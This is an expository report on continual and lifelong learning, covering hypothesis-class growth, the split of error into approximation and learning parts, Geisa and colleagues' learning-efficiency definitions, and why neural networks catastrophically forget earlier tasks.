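# Continual and lifelong learning: catastrophic forgetting and the growth of the hypothesis class

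## Tasks, hypotheses and hypothesis classes

Continual learning, which many authors also call lifelong learning, is the branch of machine learning that deals with systems whose training data change over time, usually because one task follows another. Its best-known problem is catastrophic forgetting. When a neural network is trained on one task and then on a second, its performance on the first often collapses. This can happen even when the network has enough capacity for both tasks. In *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting*, van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi (2024) point out that the same network can learn both if examples of the two alternate during training. In other cases, no setting of the model's parameters would work for all its tasks. Distinguishing these two cases requires some vocabulary from statistical learning theory.

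### Inputs, labels and risk

In a simple example, the inputs are points on a sheet of paper, x = (x₁, x₂), and each point's label, y, is its colour, red or blue. A hypothesis is a function from inputs to labels, so here it is a rule that assigns a colour to every point on the sheet. One such rule uses a straight line to divide the sheet into a red side and a blue side. Then h(x) is red when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b > 0 and blue otherwise, so the three numbers w₁, w₂ and b determine the rule. The hypothesis class, H, is the set of all hypotheses that a learner can produce with the resources it has. If a learner can only draw straight lines, H contains exactly the rules of this form.

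A loss function scores a single prediction, in the simplest case 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. The risk of a hypothesis, R(h), is its expected loss over the distribution that supplies the inputs and labels. With the 0–1 loss, the risk is the expected share of future points that the hypothesis will get wrong. The learner cannot compute the risk because it has only n examples, not the distribution itself. It can compute only the empirical risk, which is the average loss on those examples.

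A task is a prediction problem with its own distribution and its own measure of error. Textbook theory assumes that training and test examples come from the same distribution. Geisa, Mehta and colleagues (2021) drop that assumption in *Towards a theory of out-of-distribution learning*. This is necessary for a sequence of tasks because the newest data come from one task, while the evaluation may cover all of them.

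### The two parts of error

In a simple example, four tight clusters of points lie at the corners of a square, each containing a quarter of the points. The top left and bottom right clusters are red, and the other two are blue, but a random 2% of the points are labelled with the wrong colour. Even a rule that predicts every point's true colour therefore disagrees with 2% of the labels. This lowest achievable error rate is called the Bayes risk, R*.

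No straight line has both red corners on one side and both blue corners on the other. The best a line can do is to get three corners right and sacrifice the fourth, for a risk of 26% (2% of three quarters of the points, plus 98% of the remaining quarter). Suppose now that a learner with few examples settles on a line that also clips one of the other clusters, and that its risk is 33%. With ĥ for the learned hypothesis and h° for the best member of the class, the excess over the floor divides as follows:

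R(ĥ) − R* = [R(h°) − R*] + [R(ĥ) − R(h°)]

31 points = 24 points + 7 points

The 24 points come from the hypothesis class. No line does better, so more data or longer training will not remove them. The 7 points come from learning, because the learner did not find a better line that existed.

Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, call the class part approximation error and divide the learning part into estimation error and optimisation error. Estimation error arises because the learner minimises the empirical risk instead of the true risk, and optimisation error arises when it stops short of the minimum. Jiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Error Analysis of Deep Learning*, use the same three-way division but say "statistical" instead of "estimation". Bottou and Bousquet use "excess error" for the whole distance to the Bayes risk, while Geisa and colleagues use "excess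 risk" for the class part alone. Bias and variance are closely related to approximation and estimation error, but *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (2019) warns against equating the two pairs.

A larger hypothesis class tends to reduce approximation error and increase estimation error. For classes with d adjustable numbers that enter linearly, Bottou and Bousquet give an elementary bound on estimation error proportional to √(d/n), where n is the number of examples. Quadrupling d with the same data doubles the bound. This is only an upper bound, however, and parameter counts can be misleading for neural networks. Jiao and colleagues review analyses that limit the size of the weights rather than their number, and these give meaningful guarantees even when a network has more parameters than examples. Enlarging a class therefore tends to require more data, but the number of added parameters does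 not determine how much more.

Suppose the four corners arrive as two tasks, A with the top pair and B with the bottom pair. The left corner is red in task A and blue in task B. A vertical line solves either task by itself, so the class part of the error is zero for each task, but it is 24 points for the two together. A learner that keeps a single line as it moves from A to B must therefore make errors on at least one of the tasks, however well it trains.

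If the bottom pair is recoloured so that left is red in both tasks, one vertical line classifies all four points correctly. But a learner that then trains only on B's points may tilt its line until it separates the bottom left corner from the other three. The tilted line still classifies both of B's points correctly, but it gets the top left corner wrong, which is half of task A. Training has moved the learner away from a hypothesis in the class that was good for both tasks.

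Both failures lower accuracy on A, but they call for different remedies. The learner with the tilted line needs a better training method or to see A's points again. The learner with contradictory colours needs either to know which task it faces, so that it can keep a line for each, or a richer class, such as one that includes curved boundaries. Much of the disagreement about whether a continual learner has to grow is about which of these failures it has.

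### Networks and the size of a class

A neural network computes its output in layers. Each layer forms weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs, adds constants and, except at the last layer, applies a simple non-linear function such as the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, z). The architecture consists of the number of layers, their widths, the connections and the choice of non-linear function. It defines the network's hypothesis class, which is the set of functions the network can compute under different settings of its weights and constants. Training changes these settings but not the class. For example, a network that takes images of 28 by 28 pixels, passes them through two fully connected hidden layers of 400 units and ends in ten outputs has 478,410 adjustable numbers. Widening the hidden layers removes no function from the class, because the wider network can reproduce the narrower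 one by setting the extra weights and constants to zero. The wider network may also compute functions that the narrower one could not, and a change that adds such functions is an expansion. A fixed-class learner keeps the same class however many tasks arrive, while an expanding learner adds to its class along the way. In either case, a given training procedure may be unable to reach every function in the class.

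The Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, or VC dimension, measures how rich a class of two-label hypotheses is. A class shatters a set of m points if, for each of the 2ᵐ ways to label them, some hypothesis in the class produces that labelling. The VC dimension is the largest m for which the class shatters at least one set of m points. Straight lines have a VC dimension of 3, because they can produce all eight labellings of three points that do not lie in a row but cannot produce every labelling of any four points. For example, no line can separate the corners of a square if diagonally opposite corners share a label and adjacent corners do not. *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues, 2017) proves that the VC dimension of ReLU networks with W weights and L layers grows no faster than W × L × log W, and that some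 networks come close to this limit. The limit does not depend on the data or the training. With a higher VC dimension, the learner needs more examples, in the worst case, before the empirical risk is a reliable guide to the true risk across the whole class. Even a very rich class can lack the hypothesis that a new task requires.

### Learning in sequence

In continual learning the data come in steps, and at each step the learner has free access to the current data but not to earlier data, apart from what it has stored. The steps may coincide with tasks, or one task may fade gradually into the next and return later. van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias (2022), in *Three types of incremental learning*, sort such problems by what the learner knows about task identity when the test comes. (They write "context" for what is here a task.)

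In task-incremental learning the learner knows which task each input belongs to, so it has to learn a mapping from input and task together to a label. It can keep separate parts for separate tasks, even a whole network for each, in which case it forgets nothing. The difficulty lies in sharing what the tasks have in common without paying for a new network every time. In domain-incremental learning the learner does not know the task, and need not, because the possible answers are the same throughout; learning to drive in changing weather is an example. In class-incremental learning the set of labels grows, and the learner must choose among all the labels so far. It has to work out, in effect, which task an input came from as well as the answer within that task. ("Class" in this name means a label, such as "cat", and has nothing to do with the hypothesis class.)

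The supplement to *Three types of incremental learning* illustrates the difference with a learner that sees cats and chickens first, then dogs and ducks. The table lists the question this learner must answer in each setting and the accuracy that van de Ven and colleagues measured on Split MNIST, a benchmark that divides the ten handwritten digits into five tasks of two digits each. They trained one network on the five tasks in turn, with no protection against forgetting, and another on all five at once.

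| Setting | Question at test time | Accuracy, trained in sequence | Accuracy, trained jointly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task-incremental | Cat or chicken? (or: dog or duck?) | 84.32% | 99.67% |
| Domain-incremental | Mammal or bird? | 60.13% | 98.59% |
| Class-incremental | Cat, chicken, dog or duck? | 19.89% | 98.17% |

The class-incremental score of 19.89% is about what a network would get by recognising the last two digits perfectly and labelling every other image as one of those two. Joint training shows that the same architecture can reach an error under 2%, so nearly all of the loss comes from learning. The same comparison is harder to interpret on Split CIFAR-100, which divides 100 kinds of small colour photographs into ten tasks. Class-incremental accuracy was 7.71% when the tasks were learned in sequence and 49.78% when they were learned jointly. The 42-point gap is again a failure of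 learning. Even joint training got about half the images wrong, and the comparison does not show whether the architecture was too limited or the data and training were insufficient.

Class-incremental learning also makes fixed and expanding learners harder to tell apart. A network cannot give the label "duck" until it has an output for ducks. Adding that output lets the network produce new hypotheses, so it counts as an expansion by the definition above. The expansion is minor, because in the digit network a new output adds only 401 numbers to the more than 470,000 already there, and the hidden layers that turn pixels into useful features stay as they were. A designer who knows the final number of labels can avoid expansion in the same experiment by installing all the outputs at the start. Van de Ven and colleagues tried both arrangements and found little difference in performance.

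### Why retraining from scratch is not a solution

Storing every example and retraining a model from scratch on the whole collection whenever new ones arrive prevents forgetting. Verwimp, Aljundi and colleagues (2023), in *Continual Learning*, describe this as current industry practice, though some recent large models need more than 10,000 days of processor time for a single training run. They treat it as one of two naive approaches. The other, training on the new data alone, takes less computation but causes forgetting.

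The objection to retraining is that it takes too much storage and time. Storage grows in proportion to n, the number of examples. If training on k examples takes time proportional to k, and the learner retrains after every new example, the total time is proportional to 1 + 2 + … + n = n(n + 1)/2, which grows as n². If the data arrive in a thousand equal batches and the learner retrains after each, it processes 500,500 batches instead of 1,000. Geisa and colleagues require a genuine continual learner to use storage that grows more slowly than n, or time that grows more slowly than n², or both. Without such a limit, they argue, a learner could keep all its data and retrain from scratch.

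Whether total work grows with the square of n depends on how often the learner retrains. A learner that retrains only when its collection has doubled does total work proportional to n, but it runs for long stretches on a model that has missed up to half of the data. It would pass the time test and still fail the storage test. Research has focused far more on storage. Of 77 recent conference papers that Verwimp and colleagues examined, all but three limited how many examples the learner could keep, and more than half did not mention how much computation was needed.

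Even a learner that can keep all its old data has little reason to retrain from scratch each time. *Same accuracy, twice as fast* (2025) reports a method that continues training the old model, with all the old data still available, and matches the accuracy of retraining from scratch while using 2.7 times less computation. *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory* (2026) cites an image-classification study by Shen and colleagues that updated a model in ten stages. The model matched one retrained from scratch when it trained again on all earlier data at each stage, but finished about 17 percentage points behind when it used none.

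Retraining from scratch is therefore used mainly as a benchmark for the accuracy of methods that need fewer resources. It is a benchmark only for the learning part of the error. On the four corners with contradictory colours, a learner that stores every point, retrains from scratch each time and draws the best possible straight line loses no accuracy to forgetting, but it still gets 26% of the points wrong.

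## How continual and lifelong learning have been told apart

Both names for the field date from the mid-1990s, and both come from research on agents that learn by acting. Ring's doctoral dissertation, *Continual Learning in Reinforcement Environments* (1994), defined continual learning as the constant development of complex behaviours "with no final end in mind". Ring worked on reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards instead of labelled examples. His agent, CHILD, built each new skill on skills it already had. Its learning algorithm was constructive, meaning that it generated the neural network as it learned, and it used the same procedure to create skills and to extend them. CHILD could transfer its skills to similar but more complicated tasks and learn those faster.

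Thrun and Mitchell (1995), in *Lifelong Robot Learning*, objected that research on robot control had mostly studied single tasks in isolation. A robot that faces many tasks over its lifetime can learn what stays constant about itself and its surroundings, so it needs fewer real-world trials to learn the next task. They tried two versions of this idea on a HERO-2000 mobile robot, which learned to navigate unknown indoor spaces and to find and fetch an object. Thrun had already used the phrase "lifelong learning" in *A Lifelong Learning Perspective for Mobile Robot Control* (1994), which presented robot learning as a lifelong problem.

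Neither Ring's abstract nor Thrun and Mitchell's mentions forgetting. Both are about forward transfer, in which earlier learning makes later learning easier. Ring's continual learner also grew, so the early literature gives no reason to reserve "lifelong" for learners that grow.

Most later authors treat the names as synonyms. Mazumder and Liu (2022), in *Lifelong and Continual Learning Dialogue Systems*, write that the two now mean the same thing but that research under each name used to have a different focus. Researchers in "lifelong learning" studied how a learner that has finished N tasks can use what it kept from them to learn task N + 1 better. They usually assumed that the tasks were similar and that the learner knew which task it faced. "Continual learning" became the usual name among deep-learning researchers, whose main concern was catastrophic forgetting. Chen and Liu's earlier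 textbook, *Lifelong Machine Learning* (second edition, 2018), treated continual learning in deep networks as a single chapter under the lifelong heading. By 2022, Mazumder and Liu were using "continual learning" for the whole field.

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark for agents built on language models, likewise describes the continual and lifelong learning of the 1990s as one body of work with one goal. Its definition of continual learning includes agents whose model weights stay frozen while a store of notes and skills outside the model changes with experience. The paper does not switch to the term "lifelong" when that store grows.

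### Other places to draw the line

Some authors separate the terms, but they disagree about how. In *Understanding Continual Learning Settings with Data Distribution Drift Analysis*, Lesort, Caccia and Rish (2021) acknowledge that "lifelong learning" has often been used as a synonym for continual learning, and they propose a narrower use. They classify problems by how the data change. They call the change domain drift when new inputs arrive but the possible labels and their meaning stay the same, and they reserve "lifelong learning" for this case. They call it incremental learning when new labels arrive, and real concept drift when the correct label for the same input changes. Continual learning covers all three cases.

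One of their examples of incremental learning is a classifier that recognises every known species of frog and needs another output when a researcher discovers a new one. A lifelong learner in their sense has a fixed output space, because every label in the later data has already occurred in the earlier data, and it goes on improving at the same skill. Their example is a weather model that must keep working as the climate warms. This example fits their definition awkwardly, because the definition excludes real concept drift. If warming changes which weather follows from a given set of observations, the correct answer for the same input has changed.

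A learner may also need a larger hypothesis class even when its output space stays fixed, and the distinction drawn by Lesort and colleagues leaves this open. Tasks A and B on the four corners, with contradictory colours, are an example. Task B brings new points, but the labels are still red and blue and no old point changes colour, so this is lifelong learning by their definition. A learner that can draw only one straight line, and does not know which task it faces, will get at least one of the four corners wrong until it expands its hypothesis class.

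*Bridging Lifelong and Multi-Task Representation Learning via Algorithm and Complexity Measure* (2025) draws a different distinction. In its setting, a lifelong learner meets a sequence of tasks that share an underlying representation and decides how many examples to request from each, and the goal is to keep the total small. The paper mentions continual learning as a possible extension in which old tasks can reappear. But Vogelstein, Dey and colleagues (2020), in *Representation Ensembling for Synergistic Lifelong Learning with Quasilinear Complexity*, count the return of old tasks as part of lifelong learning and use it to distinguish lifelong learning from ordinary online learning. They also write "continual (or lifelong) learning", apparently using the terms as synonyms.

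Several members of that team later wrote the paper that separates the terms most explicitly. In it, Geisa and colleagues treat lifelong learning as the more general term and define both using a measure of how much a learner gains from data.

### Learning efficiency

In their framework a learner is a procedure f that takes a data set and returns a hypothesis. The error of the learner on task t, written Eₜ(S), is the risk of the hypothesis it returns, averaged over the different data sets S that the same source might have supplied. Learning efficiency compares this error for two data sets:

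LEₜ(S, S′) = Eₜ(S) / Eₜ(S′)

S′ usually contains everything in S and more. If the ratio is above 1, the additional data reduced the error on task t. If it is below 1, the learner has forgotten about task t. Geisa and colleagues offer this definition of forgetting because they had never seen a formal one. Many of their formulas use the logarithm of the ratio, which is positive exactly when the ratio is above 1.

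The measure is meant to compare a learner with itself, so the learner and its settings must be the same in the numerator and the denominator. If one algorithm reaches a higher accuracy than another on a new task, it may have made better use of data from other tasks, or its built-in assumptions may have suited the task from the start. Comparing an algorithm with itself rules out the second explanation. This requires extra computation, because the learner must be trained separately on each task's own data to obtain the baseline.

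For a sequence of tasks, Sₜ is the data from task t alone, S≤ₜ is all data up to and including the last example from task t, and S is the data from the whole sequence. The efficiency then splits into two factors.

Eₜ(Sₜ) / Eₜ(S) = [Eₜ(Sₜ) / Eₜ(S≤ₜ)] × [Eₜ(S≤ₜ) / Eₜ(S)]

The factor for data that came before is the forward learning efficiency, and the factor for data that came after is the backward learning efficiency. Suppose a learner has an error of 0.20 when it trains only on the task's own data. With the earlier tasks added the error is 0.16, and after the later tasks it is 0.32. Then

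0.20 / 0.32 = (0.20 / 0.16) × (0.16 / 0.32)

0.625 = 1.25 × 0.5

The earlier tasks helped, since 1.25 is above 1. The later ones doubled the error, which more than cancelled the benefit. The overall efficiency of 0.625 means that the learner has forgotten and would now do better on this task if it had never seen the others.

The overall figure can be above 1 even when later training has made performance worse. With errors of 0.20, 0.08 and 0.16, the forward factor is 2.5, the backward factor is again 0.5, and the product is 1.25. Later training has again doubled the error, but the product is above 1 because earlier training had reduced the error by more. The figure can also be below 1 when the learner has lost nothing, as can happen with the last task in a sequence. Vogelstein and colleagues point out that this task's efficiency is all forward transfer, because nothing comes after it. If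 its ratio is below 1, earlier training has made the task harder to learn. The definition of Geisa and colleagues counts this as forgetting, though the learner never knew the task any better. Most authors would call it a lack of plasticity. The two factors are therefore more informative than their product.

In an experiment by Vogelstein and colleagues, the first task resembles the four corners, with diagonally opposite clusters sharing a colour, and the second has the same clusters with the colours swapped. They trained an ordinary random forest, which averages the votes of many decision trees, on 750 points from the first task and then 750 from the second. Its error on the first task rose as it received points from the second. Their own method, Synergistic Forests, grows new trees for each task and lets every task use all the trees. The boundaries between the clusters are the same in both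 tasks, so trees grown for either one are useful for the other. The method's forward and backward efficiency were above 1 at every sample size.

The comparison is not quite even, because Synergistic Forests was given the task identity of each point and the random forest was not. When the same point is red in one task and blue in the other, no rule based on position alone can be right about both, however rich the hypothesis class, so more trees would not have helped the random forest.

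The researchers then replaced the second task with a rotated copy of the first, using 100 points from each. With no rotation, the logarithm of the backward efficiency was about 0.18. It fell to about −0.11 at 45 degrees, where the boundaries of one task cut through the middle of the other's clusters, and returned to about 0.18 at 90 degrees, where the boundaries coincide again. So the same algorithm, with the same amount of data, could improve on the first task or forget it, depending on how the tasks were related.

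With an expanding learner, a ratio above 1 has two possible causes. The learner that has seen all the tasks has more data, but it also has more trees or units than when it trained on a single task. Vogelstein and colleagues controlled for the extra size on ten image-classification tasks with 500 training examples each. On the second task, for example, they compared 20 trees, half from each task, with 20 trees that had all trained on the second task. With this control, backward efficiency did not change, but forward efficiency was above 1 only once the learner had seen enough tasks, so part of the apparent forward transfer early in the sequence came from the additional trees. A learning efficiency reported for a growing model is hard to interpret without such a control.

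### The definition of continual learning

Geisa and colleagues arrange types of learning in a hierarchy, in which each type includes the simpler ones as special cases. Transfer learning has one task and some additional data from elsewhere. Multitask learning has several tasks, and meta-learning allows for tasks that the learner has not yet met. In continual learning the tasks also arrive over time, from a process that may itself change, and the learner has limited computation. Each task has a weight wₜ for its importance. The weights are not negative and sum to 1. A learner has learned continually if

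log Σₜ wₜ · LEₜ(Sₜ, S) > 0,

which is to say, if the weighted average of its learning efficiencies is above 1. With equal weights they call this weak continual learning. Strong continual learning requires the condition to hold for every possible choice of weights, and so requires an efficiency above 1 on every single task.

The weak definition is very lenient, because a learner can meet it while forgetting a task and doing worse overall. Suppose a learner's error on each of two equally weighted tasks is 0.20 when it learns them separately, and that after the whole sequence the errors are 0.10 and 0.40. Its efficiencies are 2.0 and 0.5, which average 1.25, so it counts as learning continually. But it has forgotten the second task, and its average error has risen from 0.20 to 0.25. This is a worse result by the goal Geisa and colleagues set elsewhere in the paper, which is to minimise the weighted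 sum of the learner's errors.

This happens because halving an error raises a ratio of 1 by 1.0, while doubling an error lowers it by only 0.5. If the test averaged the logarithms instead of taking the logarithm of the average, the two changes would cancel and this learner would come out exactly even. The test would be stricter, but it would still disagree with the goal, because the learner would count as no worse than before even though its average error had gone up.

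In the paper, "error" can mean either the expected risk or the expected risk minus the lowest achievable risk (the Bayes risk). The choice cannot move the ratio for a single task across 1, because subtracting the same number from both errors leaves the larger one larger, but it can move an average across 1. Suppose the expected risk falls from 0.30 to 0.20 on one task and rises from 0.10 to 0.25 on another. The efficiencies are 1.5 and 0.4, so the average is 0.95 and the learner fails. If the Bayes risk is 0.10 on the first task and zero on the second, subtracting it gives efficiencies of 2.0 and 0.4. The average is then 1.2, and the same learner passes.

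The definition is stricter in another respect. A learner that keeps a separate network for each task forgets nothing but also gains nothing from the other tasks. All its efficiencies are exactly 1, the logarithm is 0, and it has not learned continually even in the weak sense. This is intentional, because Vogelstein and colleagues had argued that avoiding forgetting is too low a goal and that new data should improve performance on both past and future tasks. They reserved the term "synergistic learning" for an efficiency above 1 on every task, and reported that both their algorithms achieved this on the ten image tasks. They used "catastrophic forgetting" only for an efficiency below 1 on every task. This usage is unusually narrow, since it excludes a network that lost nine tasks completely and improved on the tenth.

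Geisa and colleagues allow for stricter standards. Besides the strong version, they suggest that requiring both forward and backward gains may sometimes be desirable. Anyone who claims that a system learns continually in their sense would have to specify the version and the weights.

### What changes over a lifetime

According to Geisa and colleagues, the weight on each task and the learner's resources can change over the life of a lifelong learner, but both stay fixed in continual learning. For example, a frog no longer needs to swim like a tadpole, so the weight on that skill drops to zero after metamorphosis. Resources are the limits on what the learner can store and compute.

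Some forgetting is harmless when the weights on tasks can change. Suppose a learner has an efficiency of 0.5 on an old task and 1.3 on a new one. With equal weights the average is 0.9, and the learner fails. If the old task has lost most of its importance and the weights are now 0.1 and 0.9, the average is 1.22, and the learner passes. A learner with limited capacity would then be right to give up performance on the old task. But this means little unless the weights come from outside the learner, because any system that improved on at least one task could otherwise pass by putting all the weight on that task. Geisa and colleagues describe a weight in one place as the extent to which the learner prioritises a task and in another as how much "one" cares about it, which leaves open who sets the weights.

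They divide the change in resources into three phases of life:

- A juvenile learner can add resources as more data and tasks arrive, and so builds new capacity to represent things.
- An adult learner has fixed resources. It has to obtain new abilities by recombining what it already has.
- A geriatric learner has shrinking resources and must choose what to keep, so that it does not lose crucial skills. Their example of a crucial skill is breathing.

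Growth occurs only in the juvenile phase. In this report's terms, a learner that went through all three phases would be an expanding learner, then a fixed-class learner, and finally one whose hypothesis class shrank. The claim that lifelong learners must expand their hypothesis class is therefore stronger than anything in the paper. Even for the juvenile phase, the paper's wording is only that the learner "can" increase its resources. Lifelong learning is also meant to generalise continual learning, so it includes the special case in which the weights and resources do not change.

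A learner can also use more resources without enlarging its hypothesis class. One that stores every example and trains a network of constant size on all of them needs ever more storage, but the set of functions the network can compute stays the same. Vogelstein and colleagues are inconsistent about whether stored data adds capacity. In their discussion they treat storing data as equivalent to adding parameters, but in their comparison of algorithms they list this kind of learner as having fixed capacity.

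The three phases grew out of an analogy in that earlier paper, which compared methods with fixed resources to adult brains and methods that add resources to developing ones. The paper also reports a small experiment on moving from the developing phase to the adult one. The researchers trained Synergistic Forests on nine image tasks with 50 trees per task. For the tenth task they could grow 50 new trees, reuse the 50 most suitable of the 450 existing ones, or grow 25 and reuse 25. Growing new trees gave the lowest error until the new task had 5,000 training examples, when the mixture did better. Reuse alone was nearly as good as growth. This suggests that an adult phase is feasible after enough varied experience, but the experiment covers only one task after the switch, and the researchers made the switch themselves. Geisa and colleagues wrote in 2021 that they knew of no algorithm that could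 handle the changing weights and resources of a whole lifetime.

Their condition for lifelong learning adds up the efficiencies over time as well as over tasks. With wₜ,ᵤ for the weight on task t at time u, and LEₜ,ᵤ for the efficiency on that task at that time, a learner has learned lifelong if

log Σᵤ Σₜ wₜ,ᵤ · LEₜ,ᵤ(Sₜ, S) > 0.

Geisa and colleagues call the sum a convex combination, which would mean that all the weights add up to 1. They state this requirement for continual learning but not for lifelong learning. If the weights instead add up to 1 at each moment, which is the natural extension of the continual case, a learner can pass simply by having a longer life. For example, a learner with an efficiency of 0.625 on every task has forgotten something about all of them, but it scores 0.625 and fails when measured once, and scores 1.25 and passes when measured twice.

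Making the weights add up to 1 over all tasks and times together fixes this, and the score stays at 0.625 however often anyone measures it. But someone must decide how much each period of life counts, and moments cannot all have the same positive weight if life has no fixed end. The formula also has no term for resources, which matter only by limiting which hypotheses and learners are available at a given time. A learner with constant resources can therefore satisfy the condition, as can one whose resources grow.

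### Which hypotheses may change

Geisa and colleagues write H for the hypotheses that the task allows and H′ for those that the learner can produce. The two sets can differ. In their example, the task allows any linear function, but the learner searches only linear functions of one form, known as Fisher's linear discriminant. The hypothesis class discussed so far is H′, and expansion is a change to H′.

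Either set can change without the other. In the four-corners example, the task may allow any rule for colouring the sheet, including curved boundaries, while the learner can draw only straight lines. If the learner becomes able to draw curves, H′ grows and H stays the same. In the example with cats, chickens, dogs and ducks, H grows when "duck" becomes a possible answer, but H′ doesn't have to grow if the network had all the outputs from the start.

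The distinction matters because H, the set of allowed hypotheses, can change in continual learning too. Geisa and colleagues list the components of a task's setting, including the inputs, the possible answers, the measure of risk and H, and hold that in continual learning any of these may change at any time. A change in H therefore does not distinguish lifelong learning from continual learning, and the difference would have to lie in what is available to the learner.

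Even there the formal boundary is unclear. The same list of components includes the set of learners to choose from, so if everything on the list can change in continual learning, that set can too. Yet according to the paper, the changing resources of lifelong learning can be expressed through the sets of available hypotheses and learners. The three phases are clear as a description, but the mathematics does not exclude them from continual learning.

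### The limits on storage and time

Geisa and colleagues require a continual learner's storage to grow more slowly than n "and/or" its time to grow more slowly than n². These limits also allow growth. For example, a learner with storage proportional to √n would have ten times as much after a million examples as after ten thousand, and could use the extra storage to expand its hypothesis class while remaining a continual learner. So the distinguishing feature of lifelong learning must be a change in the limits themselves, as when a growing learner reaches adulthood and has to stop growing.

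These limits are conventions about what to call a learner, not proofs about how much memory continual learning needs. Geisa and colleagues state that they exclude some well-known methods, including elastic weight consolidation, which discourages changes to weights that were important for earlier tasks, and progressive networks, which add a new network for every task and connect it to all the previous ones. Some generalisations of both methods do comply, they add.

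The calculations behind this come from Vogelstein and colleagues. The table gives the rates at which storage and time grow with the number of examples n and the number of tasks T, leaving out constant and logarithmic factors. The last two columns give the same rates when every task has the same number of examples, so that T grows in proportion to n. Total replay stores all the data and retrains on all of it whenever a new task arrives.

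| Method | Storage | Time | Storage if T grows with n | Time if T grows with n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elastic weight consolidation | T | nT | n | n² |
| Online version of the same method | constant | n | constant | n |
| Progressive networks | T² | nT | n² | n² |
| Total replay | n | nT | n | n² |
| Synergistic Forests | n | n | n | n |

Geisa and colleagues say that elastic weight consolidation and progressive networks meet neither limit when every task has the same number of examples. Progressive networks need more storage than a learner that keeps all its data, because the number of connections between the networks grows with the square of the number of tasks. The online version of elastic weight consolidation meets both limits.

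Whether these methods count as genuine continual learners depends partly on that assumption about the tasks, however. If the number of tasks T stays the same and only the number of examples per task increases, both methods need constant storage and time proportional to n, which is well within the limits. In an intermediate case where T grows as √n, elastic weight consolidation needs storage proportional to √n and time proportional to n^1.5, and again meets both limits. Progressive networks then meet only the time limit.

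Synergistic Forests, from the same research group, keep all their old data to achieve backward transfer. Their storage therefore grows in proportion to n, and they meet only the limit on time. If "and/or" required a learner to satisfy both conditions, the group's own method would not be a continual learner. If one condition is enough, a learner may keep every example it has ever seen, as long as it processes them efficiently. Many researchers would regard that as avoiding the central difficulty, since limited access to old data is what makes forgetting a problem.

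The group has not used the names consistently either. In *Lifelong Learning*, lecture slides that cite the 2021 paper, Vogelstein includes the same two limits in the definition of lifelong learning. According to the slides, anything about a task can change over time, which is how the paper described continual learning. The slides do not mention the three phases.

Geisa and colleagues expected disagreement about their terms. They answer that the names matter only for clear communication, and that they mainly wanted to show that one framework can describe many kinds of learning. Most of the difficulties with their definitions come from the way they average learning efficiency over tasks and times, not from learning efficiency itself. They also acknowledge that the framework is far from the biological learning that inspired it. Animals have no explicit list of tasks, do not receive their experience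 as separate examples, and cannot reduce success to a single error score.

They also count nine components of a learning problem that may differ from one task to the next. Even with only two options for each, this makes 2⁹ = 512 problems that could all be called continual learning, and any one method is likely to address only a few of them. They therefore ask authors to specify which problem a method is meant to solve and how the storage and time it needs grow.

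## Why neural networks forget earlier tasks

A neural network normally uses the same weights for everything it has learned. Gradient descent, the usual training method, calculates how a slight change in each weight would affect the loss on the current examples, then moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers that loss. When the current examples all come from a new task, this calculation doesn't include the error on the old task. Each step may raise that error, lower it or leave it unchanged, and training continues in the same way in all three cases.

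Researchers understood early that training on a new task would cause some forgetting, but at first they did not expect much. Hinton and colleagues guessed in 1986 that the many small weight changes for a new task would mostly cancel out in their effect on earlier ones, as van de Ven and colleagues recount. That guess is reasonable if the changes have unrelated effects on the old answers, but they can all shift an old answer in the same direction, as a model with only two weights shows.

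### An example with two weights

The model takes two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and returns w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Both weights start at 0. Task A has one example, the input (1, 1) with a target of 2, so any two weights that add up to 2 solve it. Because the two inputs are equal, gradient descent on the squared error raises both weights equally until each reaches 1.

Task B also has one example, the input (1, 0) with a target of 0. The model now returns 1 for this input. Since x₂ is 0, w₂ has no effect on the output and its gradient is 0. Gradient descent therefore lowers w₁ to 0 and leaves w₂ at 1.

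| Weights | Output on A (target 2) | Squared error on A | Output on B (target 0) | Squared error on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), at the start | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1), after task A | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 1), after task B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 2), never reached | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each step on task B lowered w₁, which lowered the output on task A, and these changes added up. Yet the weights (0, 2) solve both tasks, so the hypothesis class was large enough. This is a failure of learning and not of capacity, like the tilted line on the four corners.

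Gradient descent misses (0, 2) because it takes the shortest route to a solution of task B, which is any point with w₁ = 0. From (1, 1), the nearest such point is (0, 1), at a distance of 1; (0, 2) is about 1.4 away. To keep the answer to task A correct, w₂ would have to rise as w₁ fell, but B's example provides no gradient for w₂.

If training returns to task A, the weights move to (0.5, 1.5), and another round of task B moves them to (0, 1.5). A's squared error after task B is now 0.25, down from 1. Each further round cuts the error to a quarter of its previous value, so it is about 0.06 after the next one, and the weights approach (0, 2). Replay uses this effect by mixing old examples into the new training. Other methods penalise changes to the weights that old tasks depend on.

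### The experiments of 1989 and 1990

McCloskey and Cohen (1989), in *Catastrophic Interference in Connectionist Networks*, trained a small network to add. They first trained it on the 17 single-digit problems that include a one until it answered all of them correctly. They then trained it on the 17 problems that include a two, and tested it on both sets after every pass. After one pass through the twos, it could no longer answer the ones correctly, and its output was often closer to a wrong number than to the right one. Its performance got much worse during that pass even on 2 + 1 and 1 + 2, which were in both sets.

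McCloskey and Cohen's second experiment compared their network with people. In a 1959 study by Barnes and Underwood, people learned a list of paired items, then a second list that paired the same cues with different responses. McCloskey and Cohen gave their network an extra input that indicated the list, so one set of weights could produce both responses to a cue. The network learned every pair when it trained on both lists together. When it trained on one list and then the other, it got almost no answers right on the first list after an amount of practice on the second that had left people with about half right. Its wrong answers tended to resemble the responses from the second list.

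McCloskey and Cohen tried changing the number of hidden units and the learning rate, training longer on the first list, and freezing some of the weights. None of these changes reduced the forgetting satisfactorily. They called the interference "catastrophic" because it was much worse than in people.

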